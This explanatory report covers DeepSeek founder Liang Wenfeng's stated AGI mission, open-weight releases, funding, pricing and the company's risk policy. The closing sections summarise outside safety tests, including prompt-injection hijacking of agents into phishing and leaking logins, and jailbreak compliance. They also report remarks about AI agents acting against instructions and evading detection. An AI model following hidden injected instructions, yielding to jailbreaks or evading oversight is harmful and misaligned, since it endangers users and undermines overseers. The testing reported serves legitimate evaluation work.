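# Liang Wenfeng's stated mission for DeepSeek: AGI with open weights

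## Who is Liang Wenfeng, and what does he say DeepSeek is for?

Liang Wenfeng is a Chinese engineer and fund manager who founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had founded earlier, provided DeepSeek's initial money and computers. DeepSeek builds large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, program and answer questions. Since the company opened, Liang has said its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can do. He gives no fixed definition of the term.

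DeepSeek also releases its models with open weights, which means anyone can download for free the numbers a model learned in training and use them to run or alter it. A company can do this while keeping its training data and much of its code private. Liang calls DeepSeek's practice open source (开源), though strictly, open source means releasing more than the weights. DeepSeek earns money by charging customers to use its models on its own servers through an API.

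Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's south coast. According to Fortune (2025), he entered Zhejiang University at 17 to study electronics and communication engineering, finished a master's degree in 2010 and opened his first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013. High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, followed in 2015. It uses mathematical models to choose its trades, and within six years it had grown to 100 billion yuan.

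High-Flyer's stock of computers grew well beyond what trading required. Liang has described going from a single graphics card, the kind of chip that trains AI models, to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021 High-Flyer put about 1 billion yuan into Firefly II, a machine with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang later said that a few cards would have been enough for investing and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. Fortune (2025) repeats a business partner's account, first given to the Financial Times, that Liang wanted a 10,000-chip cluster but could not explain why. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said. When ChatGPT set off a rush for such chips, by one count no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 of them. In May 2023 High-Flyer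 announced that its new AI organisation would be called DeepSeek.

### Three texts, unequally reliable

Liang seldom speaks in public, and most of what he has said about his aims is in three texts. Two are interviews with Yu Lili (于丽丽) of Waves (暗涌), an outlet of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr. The January 2025 profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes them as rare exceptions to his habit of staying mostly out of the public eye. He gave both on the record, so they are the strongest evidence available. Both have been translated into English, the May 2023 interview as 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, and the July 2024 interview in *Deepseek*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The 2023 translation is reliable enough to follow his argument, but not to interpret the nuance of a single word. It is rough in places, with one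 answer about performance targets making the same point several times and another containing bracketed words the translator added to fill a gap.

The 2026 investor transcript needs much more care. It is the text of a nearly four-hour meeting dated 20 May 2026, and it began to circulate online that July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published a copy, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with an editors' note explaining that speech-recognition software produced the text, AI then tidied it, and nothing in it marks who is speaking. The editors had no recording to check it against and warned of errors in names, numbers and wording. Some copies have speaker labels, which someone presumably added later.

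The errors are easy to find. In 虎嗅's copy, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession to others. Another circulating copy has "open-sourcing", which is the only reading that makes sense. *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, published in English by Momentum Works, which writes about Asia's digital economy, includes an investor's question about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office level". Momentum Works explains "MILES" as a DeepSeek training framework. Since the question is about catching up with a competitor, the phrase sounds more like software mishearing Mythos and Opus, two models from the American company Anthropic.

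Other reporting supports the gist of the leaked transcript. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that he had promised investors in at least one meeting to keep making open-source models while pursuing AGI. Bloomberg, which published the latter article, had not verified the transcript, but its sources said that DeepSeek suspended a new fundraising round in July partly because the online reports of his remarks had frustrated him. He could have been frustrated by either an accurate leak or a distorted one. The transcript's arguments are therefore safer to rely on than its exact wording, and its figures are the least reliable part.

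### From a conjecture to a staircase

"We're going to do AGI," Liang told Waves in 2023, when asked whether he would train a general model or one for finance. He said language models were probably a necessary step, so DeepSeek would start there and add vision later. He gave curiosity as his reason, and the plan he described did not depend on customers. He conjectured that human thinking may be a process of language, and that a person who believes he is thinking may really be weaving words in his head. If so, something like human intelligence could come out of a language model. He was most excited to find out whether this conjecture was true.

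A year later, in remarks published by ChinaTalk, Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come "in our lifetimes". People inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap, so the company was keeping its options open by betting on mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text) and natural language itself. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go. They are closed systems in which a machine can check an answer, so a model can teach itself by trial and error without a person marking every attempt. DeepSeek included multimodality because AGI might need contact with the world people live in.

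By 2026, Liang saw AI progress as a staircase. In the transcript, he says that each step uses the ones below it and that no work is wasted. Language models are the bottom step. He assigns chain of thought to 2025, when models solved harder problems by writing out their reasoning before answering. He says this took them past the best humans at olympiad mathematics but did not produce AGI. The step for 2026 is agents, which are models that use tools and take many actions to pursue a task.

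Liang thinks agents will also reach a ceiling, because they know only what someone has told them about the current job. After a new employee has spent two months getting to know an office, a manager can simply ask them to fetch Xiao Wang. An AI would need to be told who Xiao Wang is, what the job is and where to look, and nobody can write down everything a colleague has picked up. He thinks a model could do an employee's work if it had continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, which AI now lacks.

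Everything above that step depends on a method that does not exist yet. When investors asked Liang when the breakthrough would come, he gave no date. He said that nobody in the world had found an approach that really works, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but had not made any of them succeed. He did not think the search was expensive, since it needs ideas more than chips. His staff call it a lucky dip because anyone may take part.

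If continual learning arrives, Liang expects models to do the research that produces their own successors. He uses the word "singularity" for this, but told the investors that the process will speed up as AI takes on more of the work, without reaching a critical point. By his account in Momentum Works, a new model's first purpose is already to help DeepSeek's own developers make the next one, though for now it works only alongside people.

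Robots are the last of his steps, none of which concerns safety. People need food, housing and care, which software on a screen cannot supply, so he thinks "embodied" AI is unavoidable in the end. But building it by hand is slow and takes a lot of data, and he would rather have the models from the previous step do it.

Chain of thought and agents already existed when Liang listed them, so the staircase is a prediction only from continual learning upward. What he dropped is more telling. Multimodality, a main bet in 2024, had become a component like web search, useful in products but no longer part of his main line of research. He also no longer gave a date. And he now saw the model, which in 2023 was mostly an object of curiosity, as a tool for making better models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked text from August 2026, traces his views to a single idea, that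 machines which learn by themselves will lead to general intelligence. That is a fair reading of his position in 2026, though in 2023 he emphasized language.

Liang's spending has not strictly followed the order of his stages. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that DeepSeek has invested in two young robotics companies. It led a seed round of tens of millions of dollars for Winverse AI, which works on robot "brains" and world models, which predict how physical surroundings behave. In May, Liang had told investors that world models had little to do with the present stage. The stakes are small, and DeepSeek can hold them without changing its own research, but they suggest that he is less sure than he sounded that robots can wait.

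### How research comes before business

Liang explained in 2023 that putting research first is expensive. A company that copies an existing model can work from public papers and code, and needs only a few training runs. Research requires experiments and comparisons, most of which lead nowhere, so it takes more computing power and better people. Asked to justify the expense, he said, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't." A year later he said that other companies could build the applications and that research would "always be our top priority".

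In practice, managers leave people alone. High-Flyer set no performance targets, and DeepSeek adopted the same policy. Liang said in 2023 that his approach with new recruits was to give them something important to do and not interfere. In 2024 he said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval, and that there were no departments to get in the way. Management stepped in only once an idea looked promising. His best example is multi-head latent attention, a design that sharply cuts the memory a model needs while it runs. A young researcher surveyed how the standard attention mechanism had evolved and thought of an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting the idea to work.

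DeepSeek's hiring follows from the same belief. Liang argued that experienced people tell you immediately how to do something, while beginners have to work out what suits the current situation. Most of the people who built DeepSeek-V2, its 2024 model, were recent graduates or doctoral students of Chinese universities, and none had returned from abroad. Liang disliked the talk of their being geniuses.

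In the 2026 transcript, Liang says assigned work, such as getting a new model out, should fill no more than half of anyone's time, and people spend the rest on whatever interests them. He says they seldom work overtime, because research needs a relaxed mind and because DeepSeek turns down so much that there is less to do. The clearest example came in early 2025, when the R1 model made the company famous and brought in a crowd of users. DeepSeek kept the service running but made no push to keep those users or earn money from them. Liang compared such gains to sesame seeds and the larger prize further on to a watermelon. According to ChinaTalk, the lab even considered closing its consumer products.

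It is less certain how much of this will survive as DeepSeek grows. In the same transcript, Liang said that half of his core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing examples for models to learn from. Probably few of them chose that work out of curiosity. He also said that some departments would now need a proper hierarchy, while research stayed loose. The informal laboratory of 2024 was already changing when he described it to investors, and his description may have been shaped by the fact that he was raising money.

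### The money

Liang never opposed outside funding in principle, and in 2023 he was talking to possible funders. He found venture capitalists a poor match because they want products soon and eventually need to sell their stakes. High-Flyer's research budget supplied the money instead. In 2024 he said that he had no plans to raise funds "in the short term" and that his problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China, not money.

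In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang contributed about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes Liang's contribution as a controlling share. (An English page from 36Kr gives the yuan sums ten times too large.) His contribution was worth roughly 3 billion dollars when Bloomberg put his fortune at about 16.7 billion, which suggests that he is serious about the mission he describes.

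The funding round suspended in July later went ahead and grew. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), summarising the American outlet The Information, put it at 105.5 billion yuan at the end of October; other reports give a range starting at 100 billion. DeepSeek had doubled its target midway, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly to have a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in June. In May, according to the transcript, Liang had told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". The state's money is an investment rather than a gift, but it gives the state a large financial interest in the company.

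郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports from the company register that the 31 new backers bought into a partnership that holds about 17 per cent of DeepSeek, but have no votes in it. In a limited partnership, most members supply money and share the gains, while a managing partner makes the decisions. The managing partner here is a firm in which Liang owns 99 per cent, and it runs the partnership although it now holds only 0.0001 per cent of the capital. All the June investors except the national AI fund had accepted a similar arrangement. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's own stake in DeepSeek, direct and indirect, at about 67.42 per cent.

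A stock market listing may follow, though the evidence so far supports only that DeepSeek is preparing for one. Bloomberg reported in July that the company was making preparations and might file within the year. After the leak, there was talk of delay. In November an unnamed insider confirmed to a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek had hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies.

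Critics say Liang has gone back on his word. According to the introduction to a Chinese version of the transcript, translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026), the June funding round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". That slogan is the outlet's wording, and it does not match what he told Waves. In 2023 he was looking for funders, and he said that publishing results could go together with commercialisation. In the transcript he makes the milder claim that he and his first colleagues did not set out to get rich or to list the company. 钛媒体 has a better case when it points to what DeepSeek has done. The company raised its API prices overall in August 2026, with higher rates at peak hours, and began charging for search tools in November.

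Before those price changes, Liang described revenue as a by-product. He said DeepSeek has to build each step towards AGI anyway, and selling access to the result takes a handful of staff. When an investor asked how DeepSeek would reconcile pure research with having public shareholders, he said he wanted both. He said a few hundred million dollars from business customers would be a start, and if progress ever stopped, selling API access could support a listed company by itself. "At bottom we are a company," he said, comparing DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, which in his view never had to support itself financially.

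Liang's answer is fairly convincing on control, because none of the new investors in the partnership can use a vote to push him towards quicker profits. It is less convincing on cost, because making money can remain a by-product only while something else pays for the chips, and in 2026 High-Flyer's money was no longer enough.

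## Why does he give the models away, and has DeepSeek kept doing so?

Liang has strengthened his promise to keep DeepSeek open since he first made it. In 2023, describing a tentative business plan, he told Waves that DeepSeek could share "most" of its training results and still make money. He thought openness would set it apart from the big internet companies, whose models might come tied to their own platforms. A year later, Waves pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," he replied, in ChinaTalk's translation.

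In the 2026 transcript, Liang extended the promise to models that DeepSeek had yet to build. He told investors that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), which relays a Chinese report on the transcript. "Likely" is softer than what he said in 2024, but the new promise covers more because it includes the most advanced models, and a company can call itself open while keeping its best model to itself. Liang said DeepSeek does not do this. In one of the 52 remarks from the meeting that *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) gathered from several sources, he says that the model DeepSeek publishes is the same one it runs for its own customers.

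### His reasons

Liang's oldest reason is that a few people or companies should not monopolise the technology. In 2023 he told 于 that he wanted even a small app to be able to use large models cheaply. Open weights help with this only indirectly. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in October 2026, has 552 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even at one byte each, they fill 552 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The maker of a small app must therefore rent the model, but open weights give that person a choice of suppliers, since any firm with enough servers can offer it. This choice limits monopoly, provided other firms can run the model at a reasonable cost.

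By 2026 he had a second argument against monopoly, based on the size of the market. He told the investors that an ordinary software market may be worth a few billion dollars a year, and that a company that opens its product might keep only a small part of that. But AI could end up as a tenth of GDP, so a company could give most of that away and still be rich. A company that tried to keep it all, he argued, would meet so much resistance that it would fail. In 虎嗅's copy of the transcript, he says a company needs some mechanism that limits how much it can take. Open weights are such a mechanism, since other firms can undercut DeepSeek if it charges too much.

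The tenth of GDP is a guess that Liang offered only as an example. The larger gap in his argument is that he does not explain why sharing the gains requires sharing the weights. A company with closed models could also share the gains by charging little or by licensing its models to competitors.

In 2024 he gave a more practical argument for openness. Waves asked what would stop rivals from copying multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design. Liang answered that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not kept others from catching up. In his view, the lasting advantage is a team that learns by doing the work and a culture that lets the team keep inventing.

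Other things he has said weaken this argument. In the same interview he said that Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets, but that its lead is wide because it takes time to build a team and catch up with the next generation. In 2026 he ranked time second, after cost, among the things that will separate model companies, and said that a few months could matter. He also accepted that the United States was ahead, and hoped to cut the gap to six months and then to three. He blames that gap on computing power, not secrecy. But a short lead is still worth having if each new model renews it, and DeepSeek gives up some of its lead whenever it publishes.

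Liang also said in 2024 that open source and published papers "do not cost us anything". He said that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that a company that contributes earns respect and becomes more attractive to join. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.

The claim about cost does not hold up. After R1, many Chinese companies and public bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems, and ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when customers run its models on their own machines. By 2026 Liang himself was calling openness a concession (让利), which means giving up gains one could have kept. One English version of this passage refers to a "decision not to open source", repeating a transcription error in the copy published by Huxiu (虎嗅). The version from Elsewhere gives the line correctly.

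His claim about people is better supported. According to the transcript, DeepSeek's staff turnover is well below that of its competitors, and Liang told the investors that a stable team was the one thing he could not give up. He thought openness helped to hold the team together. He contrasted DeepSeek with Zhipu, another Chinese developer that releases its weights, which he said gave the impression of having been forced to release them. But he also admitted that losing people had been a very large risk and said the June funding round had greatly reduced it, so pride in open work was evidently not enough on its own to keep staff.

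The best-supported reason is that Liang wanted an ecosystem in which other companies build applications on DeepSeek's models. He thought Chinese chips needed an ecosystem too. He said Nvidia's lead came from a whole community of Western engineers and companies who could see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chipmakers got their information second-hand. Outsiders do build on DeepSeek's work. Brand and Lambert (2026) observe in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models.

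Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, has since added another reason. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) reports his remarks at a conference in Wuzhen that November. Gao thinks DeepSeek is competing against time, not against other developers. If it finds a cheaper way to train models, he argues, it should publish the method at once so that others can test and use it and AGI will come sooner. "When AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it," he said. His argument will persuade only people who already think AGI should come sooner, but it fits Liang's remark to investors that he would gladly help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do better.

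### Restraint and the ten-month rule

Liang describes the policy behind all this as a strategy of restraint (克制), which means giving up users, profit and exclusivity to raise the chance of reaching AGI. He told investors that only restraint could explain DeepSeek's success, because the company had started with little money, few chips and ordinary people. That account is hard to reconcile with High-Flyer's stock of Nvidia chips, which gave DeepSeek a start that few Chinese companies could match.

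DeepSeek's restraint is easiest to measure in its prices. When it released V2 in May 2024, running the model cost about 1 yuan per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Waves put that at a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. The saving came from V2's design. Multi-head latent attention needed only 5 to 13 per cent of the memory that the usual method used, and another change meant that only part of the model ran for each token.

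A price war followed. Zhipu cut a price within five days, though Liang said this was only on an entry-level product. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its main model, and then Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices. Liang said he had not meant to start a price war. He knew the large companies' costs were much higher than his and had not expected them to sell at a loss. DeepSeek's rule was to avoid both subsidies and exorbitant profits, and he said the V2 price left "just a small profit margin above costs".

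In 2026 Liang told investors more exactly how DeepSeek sets its API prices, which is so that newly bought equipment pays for itself in about ten months. At that rate, a server that costs 100,000 yuan brings in about 10,000 yuan a month. Over the three or five years across which the accounts spread its cost, it would bring in about 3.6 or 6 times its price before running costs. Salaries would reduce that return, but electricity and maintenance would hardly change it, since Liang said in 2023 that they came to only about 1 per cent of the hardware's cost per year.

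The calculation assumes that the server stays busy and that prices hold, but AI prices have tended to fall. If the server earned half as much each year as the year before, it would bring in 210,000 yuan over three years and about 232,000 over five. Better software could make up some of the loss by getting more work out of the machine.

Either way this is more than a small profit, and one of the investors at the meeting said a ten-month payback was too generous. Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices, but said he had not done so because it would hardly increase use, since everyone who wanted the model could already afford it. He thought raising prices would have just as little effect on demand, so doubling them would nearly double revenue. He cited DeepSeek's decision not to do this as evidence of restraint. He also told the investors that DeepSeek had cut the price of one model to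 a quarter of its starting level, and that staff had cheered in the company's group chat. Three months after the meeting DeepSeek raised its prices, so they may no longer follow the ten-month rule.

DeepSeek's own figures from early 2025 were even higher. ChinaTalk cites the company's analysis of an average day's service, with income of 562,027 dollars, costs of roughly 87,000 dollars and a profit equal to 545 per cent of those costs. ChinaTalk writes that R1 "earned" this money, but DeepSeek called the income theoretical and said its actual revenue was much lower. It had priced every token at R1's rates, although its chatbot was free, the V3 model was cheaper and night-time use was discounted. The costs included chip rental but not research or training.

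High margins give competitors a reason to download DeepSeek's open-weight model, charge a little less to serve it and take the customers. Liang told investors that this did not worry him, because few companies had both the will and the ability to serve the model well. He said start-ups were too small and big companies found it hard to organise the work, so only a firm of about DeepSeek's size was well placed to do it. He guessed that serving the same model would cost Alibaba or Tencent several times as much. He also said openness does no harm to a company that wants a limited profit, but would hurt one that wanted to make a hundred times its costs.

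### What DeepSeek has published

| Model | Released | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | DeepSeek's own: commercial use allowed, some uses banned |
| V3 | December 2024 | The same |
| R1 | January 2025 | MIT |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | MIT |
| V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | MIT |

DeepSeek's licences have become freer over time. Its own licence for V2 and V3 banned military use, among other things. ChinaTalk reported in August 2026 that every model since R1 had carried the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Brand and Lambert point out that DeepSeek kept using it for V4.1-Flash while other developers were writing more restrictive terms.

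DeepSeek's record on the models it sells matches what Liang said. The closest it has come to holding one back was in November 2024, when it offered an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, only through its website. It never published those weights, but two months later it released the full R1, which was stronger.

DeepSeek has never released its training data or the full code for training its main models. Its papers explain the designs in enough detail for a skilled team to learn from them, but outsiders can't repeat the training exactly or check what text went into it. Some other developers release more. Nvidia, for example, releases the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to Brand and Lambert. Liang's 2023 statement that DeepSeek would share "most" of its results describes its later practice more accurately than his term "open source".

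DeepSeek has been more unusual in giving away the software around its models. In the last week of February 2025 it published a series of tools it had written for its own use, including code for faster calculation on Nvidia chips, code for communication between chips during training, and a file system for feeding data to a large cluster. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the engine that runs its commercial service. An inference engine takes a model's weights and distributes users' requests among the chips, so it largely determines what each answer costs.

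Brand and Lambert regard DeepInfer as one of the most important open releases in months. They expect it to run DeepSeek's models far more efficiently than the free engines that hosting companies had been using, and they know of no other leading laboratory that has shared such a tool. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek makes a gross margin of up to 90 per cent on the tokens it sells using this engine. They think other hosts will adopt it quickly, which will either lower prices for DeepSeek's models or raise the hosts' margins.

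The release is a hard test of Liang's sincerity because it weakens what he told investors in May, that competitors could not match DeepSeek's costs. Five months later, the release gave competitors much of what they needed to match them.

DeepSeek did not release everything. On 1 December it added the code that runs DeepInfer on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with figures from its live service that afternoon. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, of which 97.2 per cent came from a cache (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek开源引爆行情，华为昇腾概念股14股涨停*). The cache stores work the system has already done, so when a user asks another question about the same long document, the model need not process the document again. At off-peak rates DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million input tokens from the cache and 1 yuan per million new ones, an average of about 0.05 yuan per million. A host that reused nothing would have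 to process about 36 times as much new text to answer the same requests.

DeepSeek has not fully released the cache. *热点回应丨DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (崔, 2026) quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, who lists the cache and the software that balances load between copies of the model among several missing components. DeepSeek had described the release as the full source code. Liang may be right that competitors cannot yet serve the models as cheaply, but part of the reason is that DeepSeek keeps some of its tools private.

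The Ascend release also gives the best evidence for his hope of building an ecosystem around Chinese chips. According to Liu, each Huawei card could bring in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318 yuan for an unnamed competing chip, which the industry takes to be one of Nvidia's best. The Huawei chip is well behind, but it was handling a large volume of real traffic, and other companies can now start from working code.

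### Limits on future releases

So far, the Chinese government has not stopped DeepSeek from publishing weights. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert explain that the proposal was not yet law and that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. They thought the alarm about it was overblown. Others worried that it would give the ministry a procedure it could tighten later.

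DeepSeek has set a more immediate limit itself. In a summary of its systemic-risk policy published on 3 December 2026, it says it remains committed to open weights but attaches conditions to them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model now needs one approval to run on DeepSeek's servers and a separate one before anyone can download it. DeepSeek's safety filters run on its servers and are not included with the weights, so it will test a model without the filters before releasing it.

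The policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each of four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of human control. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open one after the normal safety checks. A model that equals or beats the best open one needs further analysis, measures to reduce risk, and the approval of an ethics committee. The strictest rule covers models that match the best closed ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek may publish their weights only if it has documented evidence that the models stay safely below its red lines.

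This changes what Liang told investors in May. DeepSeek's best model is the one most likely to land in the top tier, and that will happen more often as he gets closer to AGI. DeepSeek also makes the decision internally. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and that it consults outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model, but ChinaTechNews notes that it has not promised to release the full analysis for its most capable models.

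The tiers are relative, so a model can move between them without being changed. If DeepSeek held back a model that matched the best closed systems, the model would drop to the middle tier once those systems improved. DeepSeek could then release it under the easier conditions, some months late.

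## What has he said about the dangers of AGI?

Liang has said almost nothing in public about the dangers of AGI. He does not discuss AI safety, misuse, regulation or people losing control of an AI in either Waves interview or in the 2026 transcript. A copy of the transcript that circulated as the full text does not contain the Chinese words for safety (安全), alignment (对齐, making an AI pursue the goals people intend), loss of control (失控), regulation (监管) or employment (就业). Liang uses the word for risk (风险) only for the risk of buying servers or of losing staff. Software produced and tidied the transcript, so a stray remark could have dropped out, but a real discussion would have left some trace.

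In 2024, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement was about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and didn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity. Two years later, ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting.

### The nearest he has come

In 2023 Liang told Yu that he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. Many people who worry about AI share this concern about power. But when he returned to the subject in 2026, he talked about money and did not ask who would decide what a very powerful AI does. He told investors that a company hoping to take 5 per cent of the world's GDP would lose to one content with 1 per cent, which would lose to one content with 0.1 per cent.

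Investors also raised hallucination, where a model produces false statements as if they were true. Liang said that better post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model answers, could reduce it. In Elsewhere's collection of his remarks, he says DeepSeek treats hallucination as a product problem that it will work on but not prioritize. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose user can check the answer, but harder to defend for agents, which act on the model's output.

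He came closest to discussing job losses when he explained continual learning, saying a model with this ability could replace practically everyone. (The Chinese phrase is odd and may be a mishearing.) He did not say how those people would earn a living. In his case for robots, he treats people as users of labour and leaves out that most of them also work for a living.

Liang said in 2024 that "even the opportunity to drive a taxi might be gone soon". He may have had driverless cars in mind, but he was arguing that China would come to respect serious research, not warning about AI. Parents in his home town had once thought studying useless, he said, but money was now harder to make. In the same interview he said that he judges whether something is worth doing by whether it makes society more efficient.

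Liang expects AI models to build their successors. When an investor asked whether human taste and intuition would still matter once they could, he replied that AI already has both and lacks only continual learning. The same investor asked what such an AI should do first, and Liang said it should produce the next model, and later the next robot. Another investor asked whether a model trained on human records could go beyond them. Liang thought so, and cited a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that no human had seen before. He said there might be a limit to this, but nobody can see it at present. Researchers who fear losing control of AI make much the same prediction, but they also ask how people would check the work of a system that outperforms them, which Liang did not discuss.

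### What DeepSeek has said and done

DeepSeek has said more about the dangers of AGI than Liang has. The nearest thing to a safety statement under his name is the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025 with Liang as corresponding author. In the version it posted that January, DeepSeek mentioned safety training only in passing. It added a safety evaluation during peer review.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek's risk-control system screens the conversation. It acknowledges that a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, could make R1 explain how to manufacture explosives, and that R1's skill at reasoning could make such a plan more workable. It also acknowledges that anyone with the weights could train the model further and damage its protections.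 These admissions are frank, but the paper has so many authors that they are weak evidence of what Liang himself thinks.

In December 2024 DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research on the most advanced systems. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek was testing its models for "frontier risks", including whether they could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results, so outsiders could not tell how hard the tests were.

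The clearest warning came from Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. According to Reuters, he said he was very positive about the technology but viewed its possible effect on society negatively. He thought AI could begin to threaten jobs within five to ten years and might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He said technology companies would then need to act as "defenders". Six months later, Liang made nearly the same forecast about work to investors, but presented it as the goal.

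DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 goes further than any of this, but it came more than three years after the company opened.

### The Security Council meeting

DeepSeek had a chance to speak about these dangers at the United Nations in September 2026. The day before the Security Council met to discuss AI, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that the company would brief the Council. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, Zhang's (2026) article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Moonshot was also expected to speak.

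DeepSeek probably did not speak at the UN Security Council briefing on 23 September. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four speakers: the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. A Chinese-language report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, names the same four as the invited speakers, and Xinhua would have had good reason to report a speech by a Chinese company. DeepSeek may still have sent someone to listen.

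The speakers discussed the subjects that Liang leaves out. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio described AI agents acting against instructions and trying to evade detection. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common standards for testing models and an agreement that no country would use AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for giving development and security equal weight.

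Talking about danger does not by itself make a company safe. Bengio told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Still, Altman and Amodei, unlike Liang, have publicly committed to standards that critics can hold them to.

### What outside testers found

In a podcast interview in February 2025, Amodei made an early and widely repeated criticism of DeepSeek's models. He said Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or on the internet. He said R1 did worse than any other model the company had tested, and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think such models were dangerous in this way yet, but said they might be soon. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, did not publish the details, so his account is hard to check.

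The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published a fuller study in September 2025. It ran DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 on its own servers, and compared them with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one set of tests, on hijacking, testers hid an attacker's instructions in material that an agent would read while working on a user's task, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

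The Center also asked the models openly harmful questions, using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. The Center is part of a government that sees China as a rival in AI, and it presented the results as a reason to prefer American models. But the gap is too large to attribute to the Center's framing, and it is consistent with the weakness that DeepSeek admitted in Nature that same month. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, so the 2025 figures may not hold for V4.1-Flash.

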